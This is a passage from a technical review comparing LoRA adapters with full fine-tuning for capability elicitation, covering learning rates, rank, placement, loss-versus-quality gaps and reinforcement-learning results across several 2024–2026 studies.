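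This doesn't necessarily contradict the guess behind LoRA, that the change fine-tuning makes is simple, because a full update can have a high rank without needing one. Full fine-tuning can make thousands of small changes in unrelated directions, and nothing in training removes the ones that don't help. Biderman and colleagues show that adding faint random noise to a matrix produces a similar spectrum, even though a model learns nothing from noise. They also say their result shows only that full fine-tuning doesn't typically find a low-rank solution, not that none exists. And they measured the rank only in continued pretraining on code, where adapters did badly anyway. An evaluator therefore can't use the analysis to determine what rank a task requires, but can find out by training adapters of several ranks.

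### Equal loss until the adapter fills

In September 2025, Thinking Machines tested how the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning depends on the amount of data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on Tulu3, which teaches instruction following, and on part of OpenThoughts3, which teaches reasoning. They used adapter ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. They measured loss instead of task scores because it gives cleaner trends.

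Full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters followed nearly the same curve, with loss falling by a similar amount each time the number of training steps doubled. Low-rank adapters followed this curve at first but later fell behind it, and the lowest ranks did so soonest. An adapter that has run short of capacity keeps learning, but it learns less from each further example. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank adapters did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other, which gives an idea of how much results can vary for reasons unrelated to capacity.

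These results fit the 2024 results reasonably well. Thinking Machines accepts that LoRA falls behind on datasets that resemble pretraining, and claims parity with full fine-tuning only for the small and medium datasets typical of post-training. The results for programming at ranks 16 and 64 are harder to reconcile. The two studies could both be right, because they used different models and datasets, and one scored completed programs while the other scored next-token predictions.

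### Seventy-two comparisons on customer data

In a larger study, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge trained six Qwen3 models and three Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The four datasets, which they called security, leasing, support and docs, came from customers of their employer, Baseten. Every run took one pass through 5,000 examples, and the adapter runs used rank-64 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices. They compared adapters with full fine-tuning at two batch sizes (the number of examples per training step), with each method at the best learning rate they had tried. This made 72 comparisons across the nine models and four datasets.

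Full fine-tuning had the same or a lower validation loss in all 72 comparisons. They aren't independent, since many share a model or a dataset, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be luck. But the advantage was small. The adapters recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model, and the medians for individual models ranged from 97% to 99%. If full fine-tuning cut a model's loss from 0.80 to 0.40 nats, for example, an adapter that recovered 98% of the improvement would cut it to 0.408.

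According to the paper, the adapters trained 3.1% to 12.6% of the parameters, with the largest shares in the smallest models. These percentages are approximate, since the paper gives 4.8% in one place and 3.07% in another for a rank-64 adapter on Qwen3-8B.

The datasets probably favoured the adapters. A model wrote the example answers and revised each one until it passed the customer's evaluation, so the answers were consistent and close to what a language model would naturally write. The largest dataset contained about 15 million answer tokens, which a rank-64 adapter could easily store. A dataset of human expert work in an unfamiliar field could be harder for an adapter to learn, even at the same size.

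O'Neill and colleagues also varied the rank on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using two of the datasets. Compared with rank 64, the loss was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher at rank 8 and less than 0.003 nats higher at rank 32. Rank 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 nats in three of the four tests and raised it slightly in the other. They didn't search for a new learning rate at each rank, so some of the increase at low ranks may come from the learning rate.

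### Larger models and mixtures of experts

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts. They replace each MLP layer with many alternative blocks (experts) and send each token through only a few of them, so they use far fewer parameters per token than they contain. An adapter could plausibly do worse in such a model, because each expert processes only part of the training data.

Adapters didn't do noticeably worse than full fine-tuning in O'Neill and colleagues' tests. On a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, rank-64 adapters on every expert recovered 97% to 100% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The adapters trained 2.6 billion parameters, or 8.4% of the model. The two methods finished within 0.003 nats of each other on an 80-billion-parameter model and within 0.016 nats on a 235-billion-parameter model, though with only one adapter run per dataset. On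 the 80-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning matched the adapter only after the researchers lowered its learning rate, so a poorly chosen learning rate for full fine-tuning can also make a comparison misleading.

Whether the gap grows with model size matters to anyone who tests the largest models. O'Neill and colleagues fitted this curve to the six dense Qwen3 models, the ones without experts:

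$$L(N) = L_\infty + kN^{-\beta}$$

- $L(N)$ is the validation loss of a fine-tuned model with $N$ parameters.
- $L_\infty$ is the loss that ever larger models would approach.
- $k$ is a constant that sets how far above this floor the smaller models lie.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly the distance to the floor shrinks as models grow.

At fixed default settings, $\beta$ was 0.40 to 0.51 for full fine-tuning and 0.31 to 0.40 for adapters, depending on the dataset. Making a model ten times as large reduces its loss above the floor by 65% when $\beta$ is 0.45 and by 55% when it is 0.35. Full fine-tuning therefore appears to benefit more from model size.

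Most of this difference disappears at the best learning rates, where $\beta$ becomes 0.33 to 0.41 for full fine-tuning and 0.31 to 0.40 for adapters. On the support dataset, full fine-tuning's value drops from 0.51 to 0.33, the same as the adapter's. The default learning rate for full fine-tuning probably suited the small models less well than the large ones, which made the curve look steeper. Even at the default settings, the average difference in loss between the methods shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. So the study gives no reason to expect adapters to fall further behind as models grow, although six model sizes are too few to estimate the curve precisely.

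### How a bad learning rate produces a false failure

The best learning rate for adapters in this study was almost always 0.001. O'Neill and colleagues also tried 0.003, and at that rate all 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B, across four datasets and four batch sizes, finished with a loss no better than before training. At its best learning rate, the same adapter on the same model recovered a median of 99% of full fine-tuning's improvement.

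An auditor who ran only those 16 experiments would see failures on four different tasks, and might conclude that the model lacked the skills or that adapters couldn't elicit them. Dividing one number by three would have shown that both conclusions were wrong.

A less extreme learning rate can do damage that is harder to notice. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 400 million parameters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, a task on which guessing would score 50%. They chose learning rates for the adapter and for full fine-tuning in advance, following the advice of Biderman and colleagues, and later tried rates from one eighth to five times those values. The adapter scored 86.3% to 86.9% at between one eighth and one half of its preset rate, 83.6% at the preset rate, and 68.0% at five times that rate. Full fine-tuning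 still scored 83.2% at five times its preset rate.

In the main comparison, which used preset learning rates, full fine-tuning scored 2.1 percentage points higher than the adapter, averaged over 15 runs of each method. When the comparison was repeated at the best learning rates, the adapter scored 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which counted as equivalent under a 2-point margin fixed beforehand. More runs at the preset rates would have given a more precise estimate of the original gap without revealing that those rates caused it.

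Researchers disagree about how narrow the range of good learning rates is. On the programming and mathematics questions, Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA kept improving as they raised the rate, until training broke down, and that no other rate they tried reached 90% of the best rate's score. O'Neill and colleagues found that using 0.001 for every model and dataset raised loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with choosing the best rate each time. But they measured loss on fairly easy data, and small differences in loss may correspond to larger differences in task scores. In both studies, rates just above the best one are risky, so searching for the highest workable rate makes sense only if the evaluator also keeps results from lower ones.

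The learning rate schedule also matters. O'Neill and colleagues normally used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually to near zero over each run. When they instead held the rate constant at 0.003 on Qwen3-8B, the runs ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their lowest point. An evaluator who tested only the final model would have missed a much better one from the middle of training. Saving and testing intermediate copies is an easy way to avoid this.

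### Scaling factor, placement and batch size

LoRA multiplies its correction by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank, and the advice on choosing $\alpha$ conflicts. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that an $\alpha$ of 512 beat 256 and 32 at every learning rate they tried, and they recommend setting $\alpha$ to twice the rank. At rank 64, O'Neill and colleagues found that 32 beat both 16 and 64, and Thinking Machines could not improve on 32 at any rank.

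Some of the conflict arises because $\alpha$ and the learning rate have overlapping effects. Thinking Machines show that, with the common Adam optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), doubling $\alpha$ while halving the learning rate of $B$ leaves training unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues changed $\alpha$ but kept a learning rate they had already chosen for an $\alpha$ of 32, so any other value was likely to look worse. Biderman and colleagues varied both, and report that compensating for a small $\alpha$ with a high learning rate made training unstable.

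This overlap also makes the ordering by rank in the 2024 results harder to interpret. In continued pretraining on code, Biderman and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every rank and set $\alpha$ to twice the rank. By Thinking Machines' reasoning, the rank-16 adapter then began with steps one sixteenth the size of the rank-256 adapter's. This may not have mattered much, because Biderman and colleagues used a different optimiser and had searched for good learning rates, but small steps could explain some of the low-rank adapter's deficit.

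Where adapters are placed can matter more than how many parameters they have. Hu and colleagues recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many people followed them. Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone did significantly worse than adapters on the MLP layers alone, in both a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 attention adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a rank-128 MLP adapter with 240 million. Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters didn't improve results further. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the gains came from the MLP layers.

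Thinking Machines suggests an explanation based on the start of training, when the weights have barely changed. At that point, how much training on one example changes the model's answer to another depends on how closely the two examples' gradients align across all the trainable weights. The layers with the most parameters, usually the MLP layers, contribute most to this. An adapter on every layer therefore starts out learning much as full fine-tuning does, while an attention-only adapter leaves out the largest contribution. If an auditor's fine-tuning service adapts only attention, it would be useful to report that restriction alongside the rank.

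Adapters also do worse than full fine-tuning when batches are large. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found only a small gap at a batch size of 32, and it shrank during training. At larger batch sizes the gap was wider and persisted, and raising the rank didn't help. They think a product of two matrices is harder to optimize than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss at small batch sizes, so an evaluator who controls the batch size can mostly avoid the problem by keeping it small, which also means more training steps for the same number of examples.

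### Ratios of ten and thirty-three

Published estimates differ on how many times higher the learning rate should be for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, which makes it harder to derive one from the other. Thinking Machines fitted a formula to searches on 14 models and got a ratio of 9.8, while O'Neill and colleagues report about 33. Both used an $\alpha$ of 32, so the scaling factor doesn't explain the difference.

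The spacing of the learning rates that O'Neill and colleagues tried could account for the whole discrepancy. Their values were roughly a factor of three apart, such as 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003. The best rate was usually 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00003 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of 33. If the true optima were 0.0006 and 0.00005, the true ratio would be 12, but the nearest values in their search, on a log scale, would still be 0.001 and 0.00003. Assuming that loss rises equally fast on either side of an optimum, any true ratio between about 10 and 100 could show up as 33. When they fitted a formula like the one Thinking Machines used, the data left the ratio largely undetermined.

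Real differences between the studies may also have raised the ratio. With 5,000 examples, a run has about 313 steps at a batch size of 16 and 78 at a batch size of 64. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect at first, and the adapter learns slowly until $B$ has grown. A short run spends more of its time in this slow phase, so it benefits from a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines suggest a ratio of about 15 for runs of under about 100 steps, based on preliminary evidence.

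They also held the learning rate constant, while O'Neill and colleagues usually let it decay. On Qwen3-8B, a constant rate produced better adapters than a decaying one at 0.0001 but worse adapters at 0.001, so a constant schedule seems to work better with lower rates. O'Neill and colleagues didn't run this test with full fine-tuning, so the schedule's effect on the ratio is unknown.

Other results are closer to 10. In searches by Biderman and colleagues, the best learning rate for LoRA was 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in programming and 20 times in mathematics. Alderete and colleagues found a ratio of 10. But there's no good theory behind any of these numbers. One derivation that Thinking Machines tried predicts a ratio equal to the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$.

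A ratio is therefore only a starting point for a search. If the best learning rate for full fine-tuning were 0.0001, multiplying by 10 would give 0.001, and multiplying by 33 would give 0.0033, slightly above the rate at which every Llama-3.1-8B run failed.

### Variants of LoRA

Researchers have proposed many refinements of LoRA to close the gap with full fine-tuning. Some start the matrices from different values, some change how training updates them, and others let a small adapter produce a higher-rank correction. The papers that introduce them often report substantial gains over plain LoRA.

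The variants' gains over plain LoRA mostly disappear when plain LoRA's hyperparameters are tuned just as carefully. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared nine variants with plain LoRA on mathematics, common-sense reasoning, programming and instruction following, varying the learning rate, batch size, rank and length of training. With well-chosen learning rates, the best results of all the methods were within 1–2% of each other. This agrees with the larger comparison by He and colleagues.

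Lee and colleagues also found that the methods work best in different ranges of learning rates. They attribute this to differences in how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction. Where the curvature is sharper, a step of a given size is more likely to overshoot, so the best learning rate is lower. If a paper compares two methods at a single learning rate, the method whose best range includes that rate will look better, even if the other would do equally well at a different rate.

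An auditor who can use only plain LoRA therefore loses little performance. A difference of 1–2% could still matter if a model scores just below a danger threshold, but runs of the same method can also differ by that much.

### Commercial interests and independent evidence

The two most recent broad comparisons come from companies that sell fine-tuning. Kellogg's *ThinkyMachines* (2025) notes that Thinking Machines announced Tinker, a service for training LoRA adapters, in the same week as its own study, and that the study "gave legitimacy to LoRA training". O'Neill and colleagues work at Baseten, which fine-tunes models for the customers whose data they used. Both companies benefit if customers believe cheap training works well.

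That is a reason to look for outside confirmation, though the results don't all favor adapters. O'Neill and colleagues report that full fine-tuning did at least as well as adapters in every comparison, and Thinking Machines describe several conditions in which adapters fall short. *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an informal replication by mlsquare on Qwen3-4B, also found that adapters matched full fine-tuning on small datasets and that their best learning rate was about ten times as high.

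The study by Alderete and colleagues at Fiddler AI, two of whom also have university affiliations, is more rigorous. They fixed their main comparisons before running them, trained most versions of their models 15 times, and published both the analysis that went against LoRA and the later one that didn't. But they tested only one narrow task on small models, and they searched for better learning rates only on an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

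They also trained a decoder, which generates text as chatbots do, at the preset rates. When the models learned only to give a label, full fine-tuning scored 2.7 to 2.8 percentage points higher than the adapter. When the examples included a one-sentence reason after each label, both methods scored about 83%. The adapter gained 4.0 points from the reasons, while a meaningless sentence of the same length brought no gain. The model gives its label before the reason, so it couldn't have used the reason to work out the answer, and learning to write reasons must have improved the labels themselves. An evaluator who can only use an adapter may be able to make up some of the difference with better examples.

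Older academic work tends to find that LoRA scores slightly below full fine-tuning. Alderete and colleagues cite Ding and others, who found LoRA 1.96 points behind full fine-tuning on average across more than 100 tasks, and Chen and others, who found it 0.7 to 1.9 points behind on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Chen's group used 10 to 20 runs per method, so random variation is an unlikely explanation. Better learning rates might have removed these deficits, as they did on the encoder, but that is not a safe assumption. Given these findings and the industry results, it is reasonable to expect a difference of 0 to 2 points when the dataset is small and the adapter is well tuned and has sufficient rank, though programming may be an exception.

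### What a small difference in loss can hide

An adapter that recovers 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss may not recover 98% of its improvement in task success. Loss is an average over tokens, and most tokens in an answer have little bearing on whether it is correct.

If an adapter's loss on a 1,000-token answer is 0.003 nats per token higher than full fine-tuning's, the total difference is 3 nats. If that difference is spread over word choice and punctuation, it doesn't affect the task. But the average loss would be the same if all 3 nats fell on a single decisive token, such as the choice between two chemical reagents. In that case, if the fully fine-tuned model gave the right choice a probability of 95%, the adapted model would give it about 5%.

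O'Neill and colleagues checked how well loss predicts quality by having GPT-5.5 grade the outputs of fine-tuned models against each customer's criteria. Among runs with the same model, dataset and training method, lower loss generally went with higher quality. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if the run with the lower loss always did better, was −0.88 for adapters on Qwen3-8B but only −0.38 for full fine-tuning. Loss predicted quality poorly across model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but GPT-5.5 gave the Llama outputs lower scores.

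With longer training, it became even clearer that loss did not track quality. Validation loss began to rise after about two epochs, and by the eighth it was 40% to 120% above its minimum on the harder tasks, yet the judged scores held steady or improved. The models may have become overconfident in particular wordings, which raises loss sharply but may not lower a judge's score. An evaluator who stopped training when the loss stopped falling could therefore miss a better-performing model.

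In the same experiments, after equal numbers of epochs, adapters were clearly ahead of full fine-tuning in judged quality on the leasing task and about level on support. Full fine-tuning's consistently lower loss therefore didn't lead to greater task success. This is the most direct evidence that the missing 2% is usually harmless, but the judge applied the same criteria that had shaped the training examples. The main test sets also had only 200 items each. At a pass rate near 50%, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is enough to hide a small real difference.

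Models also completed each of these tasks in a single answer. Dangerous-capability evaluations often require a long chain of correct actions, so small differences in reliability compound. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds in 13%. If each step takes 50 tokens and only one of them determines whether the step is right, the two models differ in average loss by about 0.0002 nats per token, far less than the differences O'Neill and colleagues measured between adapters and full fine-tuning.

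Allowing repeated attempts can narrow the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues let their programming models try each problem up to 256 times and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. Full fine-tuning led when attempts were few, but the gap narrowed beyond about 16. In the main text, the researchers describe the rank-256 adapter as equal from 64 attempts, but in an appendix they write that full fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout. Some of the apparent difference in capability was therefore a difference in how often the models produced solutions they could already find. An evaluator who can check answers automatically can reduce that difference by sampling more answers, without training more weights.

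## Adapters and full fine-tuning compared in reinforcement learning

A program that checks answers can also supply the scores for reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines argue that a model learns so little information from these scores that even the smallest LoRA adapter can store it.

### One score per attempt

Their argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the kind most developers use to train reasoning models. For one attempt, the update to the weights is roughly

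$$g = A\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

- $x$ is the problem, and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the model's own attempt.
- $\nabla_\theta \log P$ is the direction in which the trainable weights $\theta$ should move to make that token more likely.
- $A$ is the advantage, the attempt's score minus the average score of its group.

Everything to the right of $A$ depends only on what the model wrote, and the grade enters only through the single number $A$. A positive $A$ makes every token in the attempt more likely, and a negative $A$ makes every token less likely. The attempt may contain thousands of tokens, but the grade doesn't indicate which of them made it succeed.

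A grade of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, and less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the grade carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. That is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and nothing at 0%. A finer score adds little, since even a scale with 1,024 levels carries at most 10 bits.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information, at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters and can hold about 6 million bits, at 2 bits per parameter, so the whole run would fill about 5% of the adapter's capacity. Memorising 10,000 worked solutions would fill most of that capacity.

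Thinking Machines also apply the argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by training every weight with reinforcement learning. Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, so the grades carried at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result, but they haven't tried it.

The argument covers only what the model can learn about the reward, and other algorithms could learn more from each attempt, for instance by training the model to predict how its environment responds. More importantly, having enough storage doesn't guarantee that training will find the right change. A rank-1 adapter can add only one pattern to each matrix's output, and the useful change might need several, so only experiments can show whether such an adapter is enough.

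### Parity at rank 1

Thinking Machines first trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They avoided Qwen models because Qwen's pretraining data included material that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They tried a range of learning rates for each adapter rank and for full fine-tuning. At the best rates, adapters of every rank tested, including rank 1, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of reinforcement learning. Adapters also worked over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning did.

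They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder dataset, with attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves for the different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and so were the scores on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With both methods, the model also began to reason at greater length, checking its work and backtracking.

In a guide to reproducing Thinking Machines' results, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, reports that a rank-1 adapter's reward curve matched full fine-tuning's over 500 steps on SmolLM3-3B. This is a small confirmation, and the reward was measured on the training problems, so it doesn't show that the two models did equally well on new ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, describes an older result in which LoRA on LLaMA-7B matched or slightly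 beat full fine-tuning when the reward came from human preferences.

### Thirteen parameters

If the signal is so thin, 3 million parameters may be far more than necessary. Ordinary LoRA can't go much lower, because even at rank 1 its two matrices must be as long as the sides of the matrix they correct. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got round this with a method they call TinyLoRA:

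$$W' = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition of the original matrix $W$ and describe its two strongest patterns, which $M$ recombines. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random $2 \times 2$ matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_1$ to $v_u$, and many matrices in the model can share them, so the whole model can have as few as one trained number.

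On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76% before training, 91% after reinforcement learning on 13 parameters (26 bytes), and 95% after reinforcement learning on 120 parameters.

Some of this gain probably doesn't reflect better mathematical ability. In the paper's experiments on MATH, which use another group's evaluation setup and baselines, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K. A change in test conditions could therefore account for 12 of the 15 points. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

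The models trained on MATH are a harder test. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks and, in brackets, the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that was recovered.

| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13–16 | 37.1 (29%) | 50.1 (66%) | – |
| 196–252 | 45.0 (80%) | 53.2 (87%) | 43.7 (29%) |
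| 392–504 | 46.1 (88%) | 54.4 (95%) | 52.8 (70%) |
| 100,352–129,024 | 46.9 (93%) | 54.6 (96%) | 55.0 (80%) |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 | 59.5 |

A few hundred parameters recovered most of the improvement in the two instruction-tuned models. The third model, which Qwen's developers had specialised in mathematics, needed more. Even with 100,352 parameters, it scored 4.5 points below full fine-tuning, and on AIME it reached 30%, compared with 40% for full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning scores come from the other group's paper, so differences in training may explain part of that gap. The largest update in the table is also still much smaller than a rank-1 adapter.

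The model family mattered too. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Morris and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining, which would have left it less to learn. All of the tests were in mathematics, so they don't establish that 13 parameters would elicit a skill in another field, such as virology.

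Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at these sizes, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues think this is because an example answer doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. In reinforcement learning, features that don't affect the score cancel out over many attempts, while those that do affect it accumulate. The comparison isn't entirely fair to supervised fine-tuning, which used example answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers might have narrowed the gap.

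In the GSM8K run, the model also needed only a small fraction of the available signal. It made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the data, or 90,000 attempts in all. The grades could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the 13 trained parameters, at 16 bits each, can hold only 208 bits.

### How much reinforcement learning moves the weights

Researchers have also looked for evidence of a thin training signal in the weight changes made by full fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, examined ten models and seven training algorithms and found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, leaving the rest effectively unchanged. Many of the same parameters changed even when the random seed, training data and algorithm differed. *Reinforcement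 Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning left 70% to 95% of weights unchanged, compared with only about 5% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

The sparsity of these updates doesn't directly support small adapters, because a sparse update isn't necessarily a low-rank one. Changing only the diagonal of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns alters 0.02% of its entries, yet the change can have rank 4,096. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates reached nearly every matrix and were close to full rank, so a low-rank adapter couldn't copy them. If an adapter scores as well anyway, it must have learned a different update, as can also happen in supervised fine-tuning.

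The share of changed weights also depends on what counts as a change. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about the author's own training runs, counts a weight as changed only if it moves by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix. By that standard, no weight changed in either of two runs, one with full fine-tuning and one with LoRA, although there were very small shifts.

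The LoRA run changed the weights about a seventh as much as the full run did, relative to their original size. Little follows from this ratio because the LoRA run trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision for 100 steps, while the full run trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps. The LoRA run also left unchanged the input layer that converts tokens into vectors and the output layer that produces token probabilities, because Verma placed no adapters on them. This would be true whatever the training signal.

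After full fine-tuning on mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned at length before answering. A LoRA run on a model of the same size scored 0.467. Verma's explanation is that full fine-tuning damaged the input and output layers. Freezing those layers during full fine-tuning would test this. The runs also differed in length, with LoRA stopping at step 100 and full fine-tuning at step 200, and the learning rate for full fine-tuning may have been too high. Even so, an evaluator who relied on this fully fine-tuned model would have underestimated the original model's ability.

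### Results that go against parity

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, report a clearer deficit for LoRA. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on scores from an automatic check.) They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already imitated the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 40.5% before RLVR, 44.9% after full fine-tuning, and 42.5% with a rank-32 adapter. With a rank-1 adapter, the score stayed at 40.5%.

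LoRA's weak results may be due to the learning rate. Yin and colleagues used 0.00001 for every method in the main comparison, although the best rate for LoRA tends to be about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. They later tried lower rates for LoRA, but none higher. The scores at ranks 8, 16 and 32 were 42.3%, 43.9% and 42.5%, so they probably vary by a point or more by chance. Still, rank 1 did worst, and its failure may be due to the starting model. Much of the gain in other studies could come from answering in the right format and reasoning for longer, which this model already did.

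Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found the opposite problem. They trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems with a fixed recipe:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 79.3% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77.3% |

Rank 1's lead over full fine-tuning isn't meaningful, because full fine-tuning's score varied with a standard deviation of 7.6 points over three runs. The collapse at high rank is too large to be noise, and it can't come from a lack of capacity, because the largest adapters were the ones that failed. Neither larger batches nor more attempts per problem prevented it at rank 256. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model, and Kazakov and Javat accept that tuning the settings for each rank might remove it. Raising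 the rank is a sensible check when an adapter fails in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it can cause training to fail where a lower rank would have succeeded.

On logic puzzles, the same researchers measured 11.8% for a rank-8 adapter and 19.1% for full fine-tuning, in one run each. Limited storage is again unlikely to explain the gap, because the adapter has 22 million parameters and one pass through the 10,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each, supplies at most 80,000 bits. QuanTA, another parameter-efficient method that builds its correction from a chain of small arrays, scored 20.6% with 35 million parameters. This shows that a small update was enough, although training plain LoRA with those settings didn't produce one that performed as well.

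Two other comparisons also favour full fine-tuning:

- *SRPO* (2026), which introduces a training method for long reasoning problems, gives scores for Qwen3 models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning led rank-64 adapters by 1.8 to 3.7 points and rank-128 adapters by 1.1 to 2.3. Its rank-64 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model has 52 million parameters, while Kazakov and Javat count 174 million when they adapt every attention and MLP matrix, so it probably left some matrices out. That can hurt LoRA, as it does in supervised fine-tuning.
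- *Judging the Judges* (2026) trained models on scores that other language models gave by following written criteria. With the weakest source of scores, full fine-tuning and a rank-32 adapter were level, at 0.296 and 0.295. With the best, full fine-tuning rose to 0.330 and the adapter stayed at 0.295.

The paper attributes the second result to adapter capacity, and one would expect that result if the richer signal contained more information than the adapter could store. But a rank-32 adapter of any ordinary model can hold tens of millions of bits, far more than a few thousand scores contain. The adapted models also wrote answers that were only a quarter to half as long, which may have lowered their scores. Both methods had a fixed compute budget, so the adapter may just have learned more slowly.

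These results suggest that a well-tuned adapter usually comes within a few points of full fine-tuning on mathematics, and often matches it. When an adapter falls well short, it is rarely because it has too few parameters.

### Long tasks, mixtures of experts and the largest models

Most of these experiments were short. Kazakov and Javat's main runs took 674 steps, and Yin and colleagues trained their small model for 1,024. Developers train reasoning models for much longer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, trained for 10,400 steps. The bit count gives no particular reason to expect problems in longer runs, because a rank-64 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model could still hold the information from 100 million attempts. But slow learning or instability could build up over a long run without showing in a short one.

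Agentic tasks matter most for dangerous-capability tests. The information argument applies even more strongly to them, since a model may work for hours and receive a single grade. But a small loss of reliability also does the most damage on these tasks. According to *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), multi-turn training mainly helps models recover from errors and keep going, and doesn't improve every individual action. A comparison on single-answer mathematics problems barely tests those abilities.

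The closest evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, where adapters look worse. In *TimeWarp* (2026), models learned to use websites by imitating recorded sessions, and LoRA fell well below full fine-tuning at every rank tried. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports that LoRA behaved worse on procedures spanning many conversation turns, even though its held-out loss was lower (0.81 against 0.89). The paper argues that LoRA fails to keep track of what happened earlier, citing its rising loss on late turns. But that loss rose only from 0.92 to 0.97, and full fine-tuning finished at 1.00, so the loss figures don't explain the difference in behaviour. Both studies trained models on example sessions, which contain far more information than the grades used in reinforcement learning, so neither refutes parity under reinforcement learning.

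Mixtures of experts raise a separate doubt, because reinforcement learning can change which experts process a token. Thinking Machines tested adapters on such a model only with supervised data. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks with a rank-32 adapter on a 122-billion-parameter mixture of experts. It shows that the approach is practical at that size but doesn't compare it with full fine-tuning. The largest model in the direct comparisons above, from *SRPO*, has 32 billion parameters, well below frontier scale.

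### When no attempt succeeds

A common objection is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does already. If so, an evaluator who finds that adapters match full fine-tuning on problems the model can sometimes solve learns nothing about problems the model can't solve.

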